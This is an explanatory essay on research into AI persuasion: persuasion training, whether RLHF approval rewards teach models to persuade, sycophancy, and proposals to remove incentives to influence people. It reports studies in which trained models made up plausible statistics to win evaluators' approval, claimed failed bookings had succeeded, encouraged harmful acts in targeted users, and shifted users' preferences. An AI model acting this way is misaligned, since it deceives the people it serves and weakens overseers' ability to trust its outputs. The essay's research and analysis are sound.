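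This overlap is why Hackenburg and colleagues doubted, in the single-message study, that developers could suppress persuasion without damaging other skills. Their argument is plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether removing a model's persuasive skill would damage its other skills. There is some evidence that accuracy can improve without persuasiveness. Supervised fine-tuning on the most persuasive earlier conversations made the two open models' claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making the models significantly more persuasive. This does not show that persuasiveness can be changed without affecting accuracy.

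The accuracy rule that Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o is a more useful example for a developer because it limited what the model could persuade people of. But it would do little to stop a model from arguing one-sidedly from true facts.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies removed its advantage over expert humans. As the overlap would predict, people who talked to the constrained AI also felt that they had learned less and enjoyed the conversation less. This may be partly because they were less convinced, but an assistant that takes a minute and a half to write 50 words would also be less useful for almost everything else.

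## How much training for persuasion adds

Conversation experiments from 2025 give a rough estimate of how much persuasiveness a developer gives up by not training models to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to persuade, gave others only generic conversational training, and had both kinds argue with people about the same issues. Only one of the two persuasion training methods they tried helped much.

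### Imitating successful conversations

The first method was supervised fine-tuning on conversations that had been persuasive. These came from the first experiment, in which 13 models argued with British participants. The researchers discarded the conversations of the six least persuasive models, which had moved people less on average than a 200-word message from GPT-4o. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, their confidence in it, the issue, and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended up furthest above the prediction. They then trained two chat-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, to imitate 9,270 of these.

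Selecting the top quarter of conversations probably picks out lucky ones as well as good ones. Suppose conversations differ in quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, while everything else that affects a person's final answer has a standard deviation of 15. Most conversations in the top quarter would then be there because of the person rather than the model, so they would be only about 0.75 points more persuasive than the average conversation. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain very little persuasiveness.

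### Choosing the best of several replies

The second method uses the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. According to the supplement, these were all the usable chat data from the first experiment, whereas the main text describes them as conversations with GPT-4o. The supplement is more likely to be right, because GPT-4o held only about 33,000 persuasive conversations in that experiment.

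The researchers cut each conversation off after every turn so that the reward model could learn to judge unfinished conversations. The model learned to predict the person's final change in opinion, their next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. The researchers added the last three tasks to stop it from memorising the training data.

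In a new conversation, each turn works like this:

1. The person writes a message, such as "My mother can't walk far and needs the car to get to the chemist."
2. The persuading model writes 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. One might describe exemptions for disabled drivers, and another might cite shop takings in a town that closed its centre to cars.
3. The reward model scores each candidate by how far it expects the person's opinion to move.
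4. The person sees only the reply with the highest score.

The persuading model's weights do not change. The model could have written every reply the person reads without help, so the method shows what it can already do when a reward model chooses among its candidate replies. But the model would hardly ever make the same choices by itself. If it picked one of the 12 candidates at random on each of seven turns, it would match all the reward model's choices about once in 36 million conversations.

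How much the choosing can help depends on how much the candidates differ. If their persuasiveness roughly follows a normal distribution, the expected gain on a single reply is

$$\text{gain} \approx \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and that true persuasiveness, and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 candidates $m_k$ is about 1.63, and for 20 it is about 1.87, so the extra eight candidates raise the gain by only 15%. Halving the variation between the candidates halves the gain.

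### What the two methods added

The researchers tested each method alone and both together in the experiment that began in March 2025. The table shows the persuasive effect in points, averaged over the persuasion prompts.

| Model | Generic training only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

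Across the 8B and 405B models, the reward model added 2.32 points (interval 1.89 to 2.75). Supervised fine-tuning added a non-significant 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), and combining the two was hardly better than the reward model alone. The abstract's figure of up to 51% more persuasiveness from post-training matches the reward model's effect on the 8B model, which rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The gain for the 405B model was 28%.

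With the reward model, the 8B model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people by 8.55 points in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems from small open models and so avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. This is partly right, because the model that wrote the replies was small enough to run on a laptop. But the reward model that chose them was a version of GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's servers and trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need their own reward model, and the experiments do not show how well a small one would work.

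The reward model helped developer post-trained models much less:

| Model | Experiment began | As released | With reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2025 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | March 2025 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | April 2025 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | April 2025 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
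| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | April 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | April 2025 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

The average gain was 0.63 points (interval 0.21 to 1.05). The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. Alternatively, developers' own training may already have taught the models much of what the reward model was selecting for. The March result, an average gain of about zero, has a margin of error of nearly a point either way, so it conflicts with this result less than it appears to.

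### Two ways to read the same numbers

The paper's main claim is that post-training matters more than scale. Its data also support the claim, measured from a different baseline, that most of a model's persuasive skill is there before any persuasion training.

For the first claim, the baseline is the model a developer already has, and the comparison is between ways to improve it. At the slope for chat-tuned models, 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching the reward model's 2.32 points would take

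$$10^{2.32/1.83} \approx 18$$

times as much pretraining compute. If the amount of pretraining text stays the same, that means going from 8 billion parameters to nearly 150 billion. The equivalent is uncertain. The interval around the slope alone allows anything from 11 to 43 times, and the figure would be higher for large models if the gains from scale shrink as compute grows. For the developer post-trained models, the 0.63-point gain is worth only a little more than a doubling of compute.

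For the second claim, the baseline is the control group. The 8B model moved people by 5.93 points with generic training and by 8.97 with the reward model, so it had about two thirds of the larger effect (plus or minus about ten percentage points) before any persuasion training. The share was 78% for the 405B model and about 94% for the average developer post-trained model.

Scale also mattered more over the whole range of models than a comparison between the reward model and a single tenfold increase in compute suggests. From the smallest chat-tuned model to the largest, the persuasive effect rose from 1.24 to 8.70 points, a gain more than three times the reward model's. Extra scale looks weak beside post-training mainly because frontier developers have already used most of the scale they can afford.

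A developer deciding whether to reward persuasion needs to know how much persuasiveness a model would lose without the reward. In these experiments, leaving it out reduced the open models' effect by two or three points out of about nine, so at least two thirds of the effect remained. For the commercial models the measured loss was under a point, but the full loss may be larger, because their undisclosed post-training may already have rewarded something close to persuasion.

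The two-thirds share also depends on how strong the training is. Hackenburg and colleagues call their result a probable lower bound, because the reward model chose only between replies written under the same prompt. The information prompt was 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic one, so a reward model that could also choose between prompts would probably have increased persuasion more. A stronger method would use reinforcement learning to update the persuading model itself with the reward model's scores, which could produce replies that the model would otherwise almost never write. It could also teach the model to write replies that score well without persuading anyone. The experiments did not include this method, so the two-thirds share is better treated as an upper estimate of what remains without persuasion training.

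### Training on tweets

Earlier evidence suggested that training can make up for a model's smaller size. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) report that larger models are generally more persuasive, but that a small model fine-tuned on persuasion data can be more persuasive than models 13 to 100 times larger, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

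The researchers, who worked at Adobe, collected 180 million tweets that companies posted between 2007 and January 2023. They filtered these down to 13.2 million, for example by dropping replies, very short tweets and anything from before 2015. Marketing teams often post the same message twice in different words, and one version gets far more likes. The researchers therefore looked for tweets with similar content that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other, and made about 1.6 million pairs in which one tweet had clearly more likes. Because the sender, the audience and roughly the date are the same within a pair, the difference in likes should come mostly from the wording or the image.

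Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to turn the less popular version of a tweet into the more popular one, a task they call "transsuasion". The model improved further when its training included machine-written explanations of why one tweet might do better than another. Their benchmark, PersuasionBench, tests whether a model can predict which of two versions will do better and whether it can write a better one. They scored the results with standard text-similarity measures, language-model judges and human judges. They report that the skill carried over well from tweets to websites, debates and arguments.

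This is weaker evidence about persuasion than the conversation experiments, because people can like a tweet without changing their opinion. Someone who likes a shoe company's tweet may already own the shoes. The fine-tuned model had also seen more than a million examples of what makes a company tweet popular, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4 on tweets. The reported transfer to other kinds of text makes this advantage less of a worry, but those tests do not measure how far a reader's views would move on a 0 to 100 scale.

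Singh and colleagues say that their results challenge the assumption that persuasiveness depends on scale, and they criticise laws that single out AI models by training compute. The criticism is reasonable, and the 8B model's results in the conversation experiments support it. But beating a larger model that has had no persuasion training does not show that size stops mattering once both have been trained. Llama-3.1-405B was 1.7 points more persuasive than the 8B version without the reward model, and still 0.8 points more persuasive with it.

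### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues report a maximum effect of 15.9 points for a system that combines everything that worked, compared with an average of 9.4 points across all conversations. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the change in opinion for each combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They then measured how far people had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the maximum was 26.1 points and the average was 15.2.

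The researchers observed the 15.9-point effect rather than extrapolating it, but it is not an upper limit, because it comes from the best combinations they tried in spring 2025. With 500 conversations, the margin of error is about a point and a half either way.

Most of the 15.9-point maximum seems to come from something other than persuasion training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, with the reward model, moved people by 12.74 points on average across the eight prompts. In that experiment, the information prompt beat the average prompt by about 3 points. Adding the two gives 15.7, close to the maximum. Without the reward model, the same sum gives 14.7, which suggests that the reward model contributed about one point. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the gains add up, and the information prompt helped this version of GPT-4o more than it helped the older one.

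An organisation that wanted to persuade people could therefore have come close to the maximum without training anything, by choosing the right commercial model and giving it a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI may still have rewarded the model for persuasion during post-training.

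## Whether rewarding human approval also trains persuasion

Developers usually reward an assistant when people approve of its answers, and a convincing answer can win approval even if it is wrong. This training may unintentionally reward persuasion, in which case it is misleading to call the assistant's persuasive skill untrained. The objection clearly applies to commercial models such as GPT-4o. It may also apply to the open models in the scaling experiments, depending on who wrote the examples they learned from.

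### How developers build an approval reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to give each answer a score $r$, so that the scores of answers A and B predict how often people choose A:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

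If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A. The developers then adjust the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose someone asks whether shops lost money after a nearby town closed its centre to cars. Answer A says, correctly, that takings rose in some streets and fell in others, and that a new tram line opened in the same year, so it is hard to tell why takings changed. Answer B says that takings rose by 12%, which is false but clear and confident. One rater in five checks the figures, and 90% of those who check prefer A. Of those who don't check, 80% prefer B. B wins 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 66% of the comparisons and scores higher than A by ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. Training on these scores makes answers like B more common. With these numbers, A scores higher only if more than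 43% of raters check.

Rewarding human approval resembles rewarding persuasion when raters cannot easily judge an answer for themselves, because the answer has to convince them. The resemblance is weaker when a rater already has an opinion, because the model can easily win approval by agreeing, without changing the rater's mind.

### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators and ordinary training methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One reward model for this task learned from people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The researchers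 also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write programs. They had too few human evaluations to train a reward model for coding, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot.

Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes each. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The evaluators approved a larger share of the outputs produced after training, although the share that were correct barely rose.

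| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first two columns of results show where the extra approval came from. Approving a wrong output raises both approval and evaluators' errors, while approving a correct one raises approval and reduces errors. If the share of correct outputs did not change, the Chatbot Arena training raised approval of wrong answers by (9.4 + 7.4)/2 = 8.4 points and approval of correct ones by only 1.0, both as a share of all answers. For programs, the whole gain in approval came from wrong ones. With the reward from similar answers, evaluators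 approved about 11 points more wrong answers and 5 points fewer correct ones, so the training seems to have confused evaluators as well as persuaded them.

The trained model argued better for its wrong answers, using skills that are useful for persuasion in general. Both versions made up evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model could make up plausible statistics. The trained model also argued consistently for its chosen answer, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

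In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the models fooled the evaluators much less often than after approval training. On the reading questions, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them. This suggests that the approval reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the arguments convincing.

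This is the best direct evidence for the objection because it involved real people and a widely used source of votes. But it doesn't show that the models became better at changing people's views on an issue, because the study measured only whether evaluators accepted an answer. The evaluators also depended heavily on the model's argument because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The programming result is less relevant because a program can pass a few simple tests without arguing for anything.

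### Models trained on feedback from users

Paid evaluators usually have nothing at stake in an answer, but users may act on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers updated the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. This imitates a company that trains its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

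The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in four kinds of conversation:

- *Therapy*: it encouraged users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal.
- *Booking*: when the booking system failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or discouraged the user from travelling.
- *Advice*: it left out the risks of a harmful activity that the user was considering, which made the user much more likely to take it up.
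- *Politics*: it strongly agreed with the user's views, however extreme.

The advice conversations come closest to persuasion, since the users started out unsure and the model's replies changed what they did. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulation so that users who took up the harmful activity had a good experience and could rate later replies more highly. This meant the model received more reward when it talked someone into the activity. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it still shows how a reward for satisfaction becomes a reward for persuasion when people's satisfaction depends on what they decide to do.

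In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings and talked users out of them instead. The same problems appeared with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

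No real people took part, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen with actual users, or whether the trained models would be any better at persuading them. The training changed which replies the model gave, but the model could probably have written most of them already, so the experiment is better evidence about how models use their skills than about whether they gain new ones.

### Agreeing with people

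Since these two experiments in 2024, work has concentrated on sycophancy, a related behaviour in which a model agrees with the user when it should correct or question them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had found that matching a user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

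More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between answers and used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
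|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of the advantage came from cases where the user was right. When users made moral claims that were wrong, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much raters reward agreement therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

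These results weaken the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to agree with people, but they do little to weaken Wen and colleagues' result, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded agreement, not how convincing an answer was. The questions in the reading task expressed no opinion for the model to agree with, so the Chatbot Arena reward must have taught it something else.

Developers also use language models as raters, which can create a similar pressure without any human approval. In the same study, the researchers wrote grading instructions based on values such as empathy and social harmony, and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter model. After 1,000 training steps, versions trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions trained to suppress them. The researchers picked 20 values that were especially likely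 to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

### Agreement and model size

If approval training explained why larger models persuade better, larger models might also show its other effects, such as sycophancy, more strongly. The results on sycophancy are mixed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on political and philosophical questions after the user had stated an opinion. The share of answers that matched the user's opinion rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, and by another 10% at 540 billion. Further training to follow instructions raised it again. But in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models were less sycophantic. When users kept disagreeing in a debate, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before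 answering, almost never changed its position.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One behaviour they measured was giving weight to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained-only model they tested did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Perez and colleagues (2022) had similarly found that large pretrained models already agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increases nor removes this behaviour.

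The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with post-training gave up its answers more often than its pretrained version did. The released models gave up more than half of their answers on the questions where they were least certain.

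Models gave way to claims in the question even without an approval reward. They already did so after supervised fine-tuning, when they had only imitated example answers. In the Tülu-3 family, the fine-tuned model gave way most often, and later preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, each further training stage made it worse. Larger versions of two model families, up to 72 billion parameters, responded to such claims much as the smaller ones did.

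Sycophancy may even make a model less persuasive. A chatbot arguing for a car-free city centre will not do well if it gives in as soon as the person says "I don't think that's right". Rewarding approval could therefore make a model less persuasive if it teaches the model to give in, or more persuasive if it teaches the model to defend its answers. No experiment has measured which effect is stronger, so more approval training does not necessarily mean more persuasive skill.

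### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also admitted that the update had done well in tests before release and that a small group of users who tried it had liked it, although some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off.

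This is the closest real case to the simulations by Williams and colleagues. It shows that adding a user-approval reward to a widely used product can change the model's behaviour in a way the developer does not intend or catch in time. But the change people noticed was more agreement and flattery, and OpenAI did not report whether the model had become more persuasive.

The withdrawn update also cannot explain why one version of GPT-4o was so much more persuasive than another in the 2025 conversation experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the version dated 27 March, four weeks before the update, and OpenAI says the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in April. The March version may well have been trained with other rewards for human approval, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether they made it more persuasive.

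### Who wrote the examples for the open models

The open models in the scaling experiments learned by imitation, without ratings, but the examples they imitated came from OpenAI models trained on human approval. GPT-4 wrote the answers in GPT-4 Alpaca, the dataset used in the single-message study. The conversation experiments used UltraChat, whose creators had ChatGPT's model talk to itself, with one copy playing the user and the other the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues had to filter GPT-4 Alpaca for refusals and for phrases like "As an AI language model", which the people training a model don't normally write themselves.

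The 2024 pilot study, in which three generic datasets and Meta's own post-training produced about equally persuasive models, leaves this doubt in place. The three datasets, OpenOrca, ShareGPT and GPT-4 Alpaca, all consist largely of text from OpenAI's assistants. ShareGPT, for example, is a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. The fourth model was Meta's own version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained directly on human preferences. So all four models had learned from human approval, either directly or through text from OpenAI's assistants, and the pilot had no model without such training for comparison.

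Second-hand approval might matter because the tuning data could pass on a persuasive style, even though hardly anyone would describe the examples as persuasion training. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people tend to approve of assertive and long answers even when they are flawed. An assistant trained on approval may therefore have learned to give long, confident, fact-filled answers, and a model that imitates it could pick up the same habit. In the conversation experiments, presenting many facts was the habit most closely linked to persuasion. Yao and colleagues' results make this transfer of style more plausible, since they show that imitation alone can give a model a conversational habit it lacked after pretraining.

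Still, inherited style cannot explain most of the advantage of larger models. All the chat-tuned models in the conversation experiments were trained on the same UltraChat conversations, yet the largest shifted people's views about seven times as far as the smallest, which had half a billion parameters. Larger models may be better at imitating those conversations, and the experiments cannot rule out that some of their advantage comes from absorbing more of the approved style.

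Direct comparisons of approval-trained and generically tuned models give mixed results. Meta's Llama-2 had no clear advantage in the pilot, but Alibaba's chat version of Qwen1.5 was more persuasive than the researchers' own tuning of the same model. The difference was about as large as the gain open models got from a reward model built for persuasion. Approval training might explain the difference, but Alibaba's post-training also differed in other ways, including the examples it used.

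### The reading that survives

Of the three readings of "without targeted training", only the weakest, "no persuasion reward", clearly holds for the chat-tuned models. "No approval reward" holds only in the narrow sense that the researchers used no ratings themselves. Their models imitated assistants trained on human approval, so these experiments cannot show that persuasive skill would appear without any influence from that approval. Commercial assistants were almost certainly rewarded for approval, and outsiders cannot check whether they were also rewarded for persuasion.

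The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim about general capability, that pretraining at scale followed by ordinary assistant training produces a model that can persuade. It does not show how much of the skill would remain if the assistant training had no connection to approval. Researchers could find out by tuning the same range of open models on human-written answers that raters had not selected, then repeating the conversation experiments. The OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 models would allow a second test, because their developers have released versions from before and after preference training. Researchers could compare these versions to measure how many points of persuasion that stage adds or removes.

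## What withholding a persuasion reward leaves in place

Whatever part approval plays in it, ordinary assistant training produces models that can persuade. A developer who never rewards persuasion might still hope that the resulting system will not manipulate anyone. The argument that this hope is misplaced has four premises:

- *Competence*: persuasive skill rises with general competence.
- *No reward*: nobody rewarded the models that show this rise for persuading people.
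- *Persistence*: a later training objective that omits persuasion does not remove the skill.
- *Use*: a system that has the skill will sometimes use it.

If the competence, no-reward and persistence premises are true, a developer can leave persuasion out of every objective and still end up with a system that persuades well when told to. But these premises do not show that the system would ever try. A conclusion about manipulation also requires the use premise, and the use must be manipulative, since honest argument relies on the same skill.

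### The premises about skill

The competence premise holds over a wide range of models but is weak among the newest ones. This is a limited problem for the argument, which requires only that systems competent enough to be useful are already persuasive, even if further gains in competence don't always make them more so. Nearly all the general-purpose models in the experiments were persuasive.

The chat-tuned models were not rewarded for persuasion, except perhaps indirectly through rewards for approval. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of commercial assistants. But even if a company had rewarded persuasion, stopping might not make its models much less persuasive, because the open models that researchers trained to persuade had most of their persuasive effect before that training.

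The persistence premise has the least direct evidence. A good test would be to measure a model's persuasive effect, train the model further on something unrelated, such as coding, and measure the effect again. None of the persuasion experiments did this. The closest they came was generic fine-tuning, but nobody measured the same models' persuasiveness beforehand, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning raised or lowered it.

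The way training works gives some reason to believe the premise. Let $L$ be the loss that training reduces, $S$ the model's persuasive skill and $\theta$ its parameters. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters to $\theta - \eta\nabla L$, so the skill becomes approximately

$$S(\theta - \eta\nabla L) \approx S(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L$$

The last term can be nonzero even when $L$ has no term for $S$. If the changes that reduce the loss also improve persuasion, as seems likely when the task is to explain things clearly, the product of the two gradients is negative and the skill rises. If the changes have nothing to do with persuasion, the skill stays about the same. The skill falls only if improving at the new task requires changes that damage it. Long training on a narrow task might do this, since the objective does not penalize a drop in the skill.

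Besides withholding a persuasion reward, developers can train a model to refuse, which probably explains GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories, but a refusal does not show that the model has lost the ability to persuade.

### Removing the reason to influence people

Some AI safety proposals address whether a system tries to influence people, rather than how skilled it is at doing so. They start from the fact that a system can have a reason to influence people even if its designers never explicitly reward influence. For example, if a video site rewards its recommender for clicks, and people with predictable tastes click more, the recommender gets more reward by making people's tastes more predictable.

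It is hard to fix this with a better reward, because someone would have to specify which tastes people ought to have. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive instead. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and give a person's political beliefs as one example.

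Their method relies on a diagram with arrows from the system's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to the reward. An ordinary objective scores an action $a$ by the reward $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the delicate part of the world as the action leaves it. A path-specific objective uses

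$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the delicate part would have been if the system had taken a default action $\bar a$. Changing the delicate part no longer earns anything, so the system has no reason to change it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific program scores every route as if the person were still standing there, so the short route scores zero and the program takes the long one. If it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short route. It is still just as able to push people into rivers, but it gains nothing by planning to.

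They also tried the method in a simulation of a site that recommends articles, where recommenders earned a reward for each click. The simulation periodically replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. To choose which to replace, the path-specific version scored them as if users' preferences had not responded to their recommendations. Preferences drifted less than with ordinary scoring, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

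The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that ordinary behaviour not aimed at influencing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, directly penalise a recommender's influence on users' preferences. Their method learns from past behaviour how recommendations change users' preferences, then predicts how a new recommender would change them. It compares this prediction with two changes that the researchers consider fairly safe: no change, and the change that random recommendations would cause. A recommender scores lower the further it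 moves preferences away from these.

The experiments tested the method on simulated users. The table shows how much users engaged with what they chose, measured first by their preferences at the time and then by the two safer sets of preferences. A long-term recommender maximises engagement over the whole interaction, and a short-sighted one considers only the next choice.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
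|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by leading people to choose things that had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues say it lowered engagement slightly, but the drop was 30% for the long-term recommender. Without a penalty, the short-sighted recommender also changed people's preferences, though it could gain nothing from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues call this problem instability.

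Neither proposal claims to remove a model's ability to influence people. Carroll and colleagues' method may even add to it, because a model that predicts how people's preferences respond to recommendations could be used to manipulate those people. The experiments used small recommenders that chose among existing items for simulated users. A language model that writes its own arguments is harder to control in this way, because a developer would have to predict how a person's beliefs would have developed without the conversation.

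### A chess program, a booking assistant and a tutor

Whether leaving out a persuasion reward is enough depends on where a system's competence comes from and what its job is.

A chess program that starts from random parameters and learns by playing against itself can become very strong without ever processing a sentence. It cannot persuade anyone, and it will not gain that skill if its developer never rewards persuasion. The argument's competence premise does not hold for this program, because the premise concerns the broad competence that models acquire by learning to predict human text. But starting from scratch does not guarantee a lack of influence. The recommenders in the article simulation were tiny networks that also started from scratch, and they shifted users' preferences because users' reactions affected the reward. The chess program has no such influence because its training doesn't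 involve people's reactions.

Suppose a developer builds a travel-booking assistant on a pretrained language model and rewards it only for completed bookings. The assistant can already argue, because the pretrained model could, and the reward encourages it to use that skill. In an invented example, 100 people contact the assistant, 60 who want to book and 40 who only want information. If it answers everyone neutrally, 57 of the 60 book. If it pushes everyone to book, it annoys a few customers and only 55 of the 60 book, but it also persuades 10 of the other 40. Pushing therefore earns it reward for 65 bookings instead of 57, even though the developer never rewarded persuasion itself.

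A path-specific objective would treat what people want as delicate and score each approach as if their wishes had stayed the same. The ten extra bookings would no longer count, so pushing would earn 55 and neutral answers would score higher. This addresses persuasion aimed at customers, but the assistant could still write a very persuasive advertisement for the travel company if someone asked for one.

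The tutor is the hardest case, because persuading students is part of its job. Many students believe that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones, and a tutor that explains why this is wrong without changing their minds has failed. Any sensible reward for tutoring will depend on what the student believes afterwards, so withholding a persuasion reward would mean withholding the reward for teaching.

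Beliefs about whether strikes are justified are a delicate state because there is no agreed ranking of them, unlike beliefs about falling objects, which have a right answer that a developer can reward. A developer could reward a tutor for teaching correct beliefs about falling objects and use a path-specific objective for opinions about strikes. But a history lesson about a strike teaches facts and affects opinions at the same time, so the developer would have to separate the two effects.

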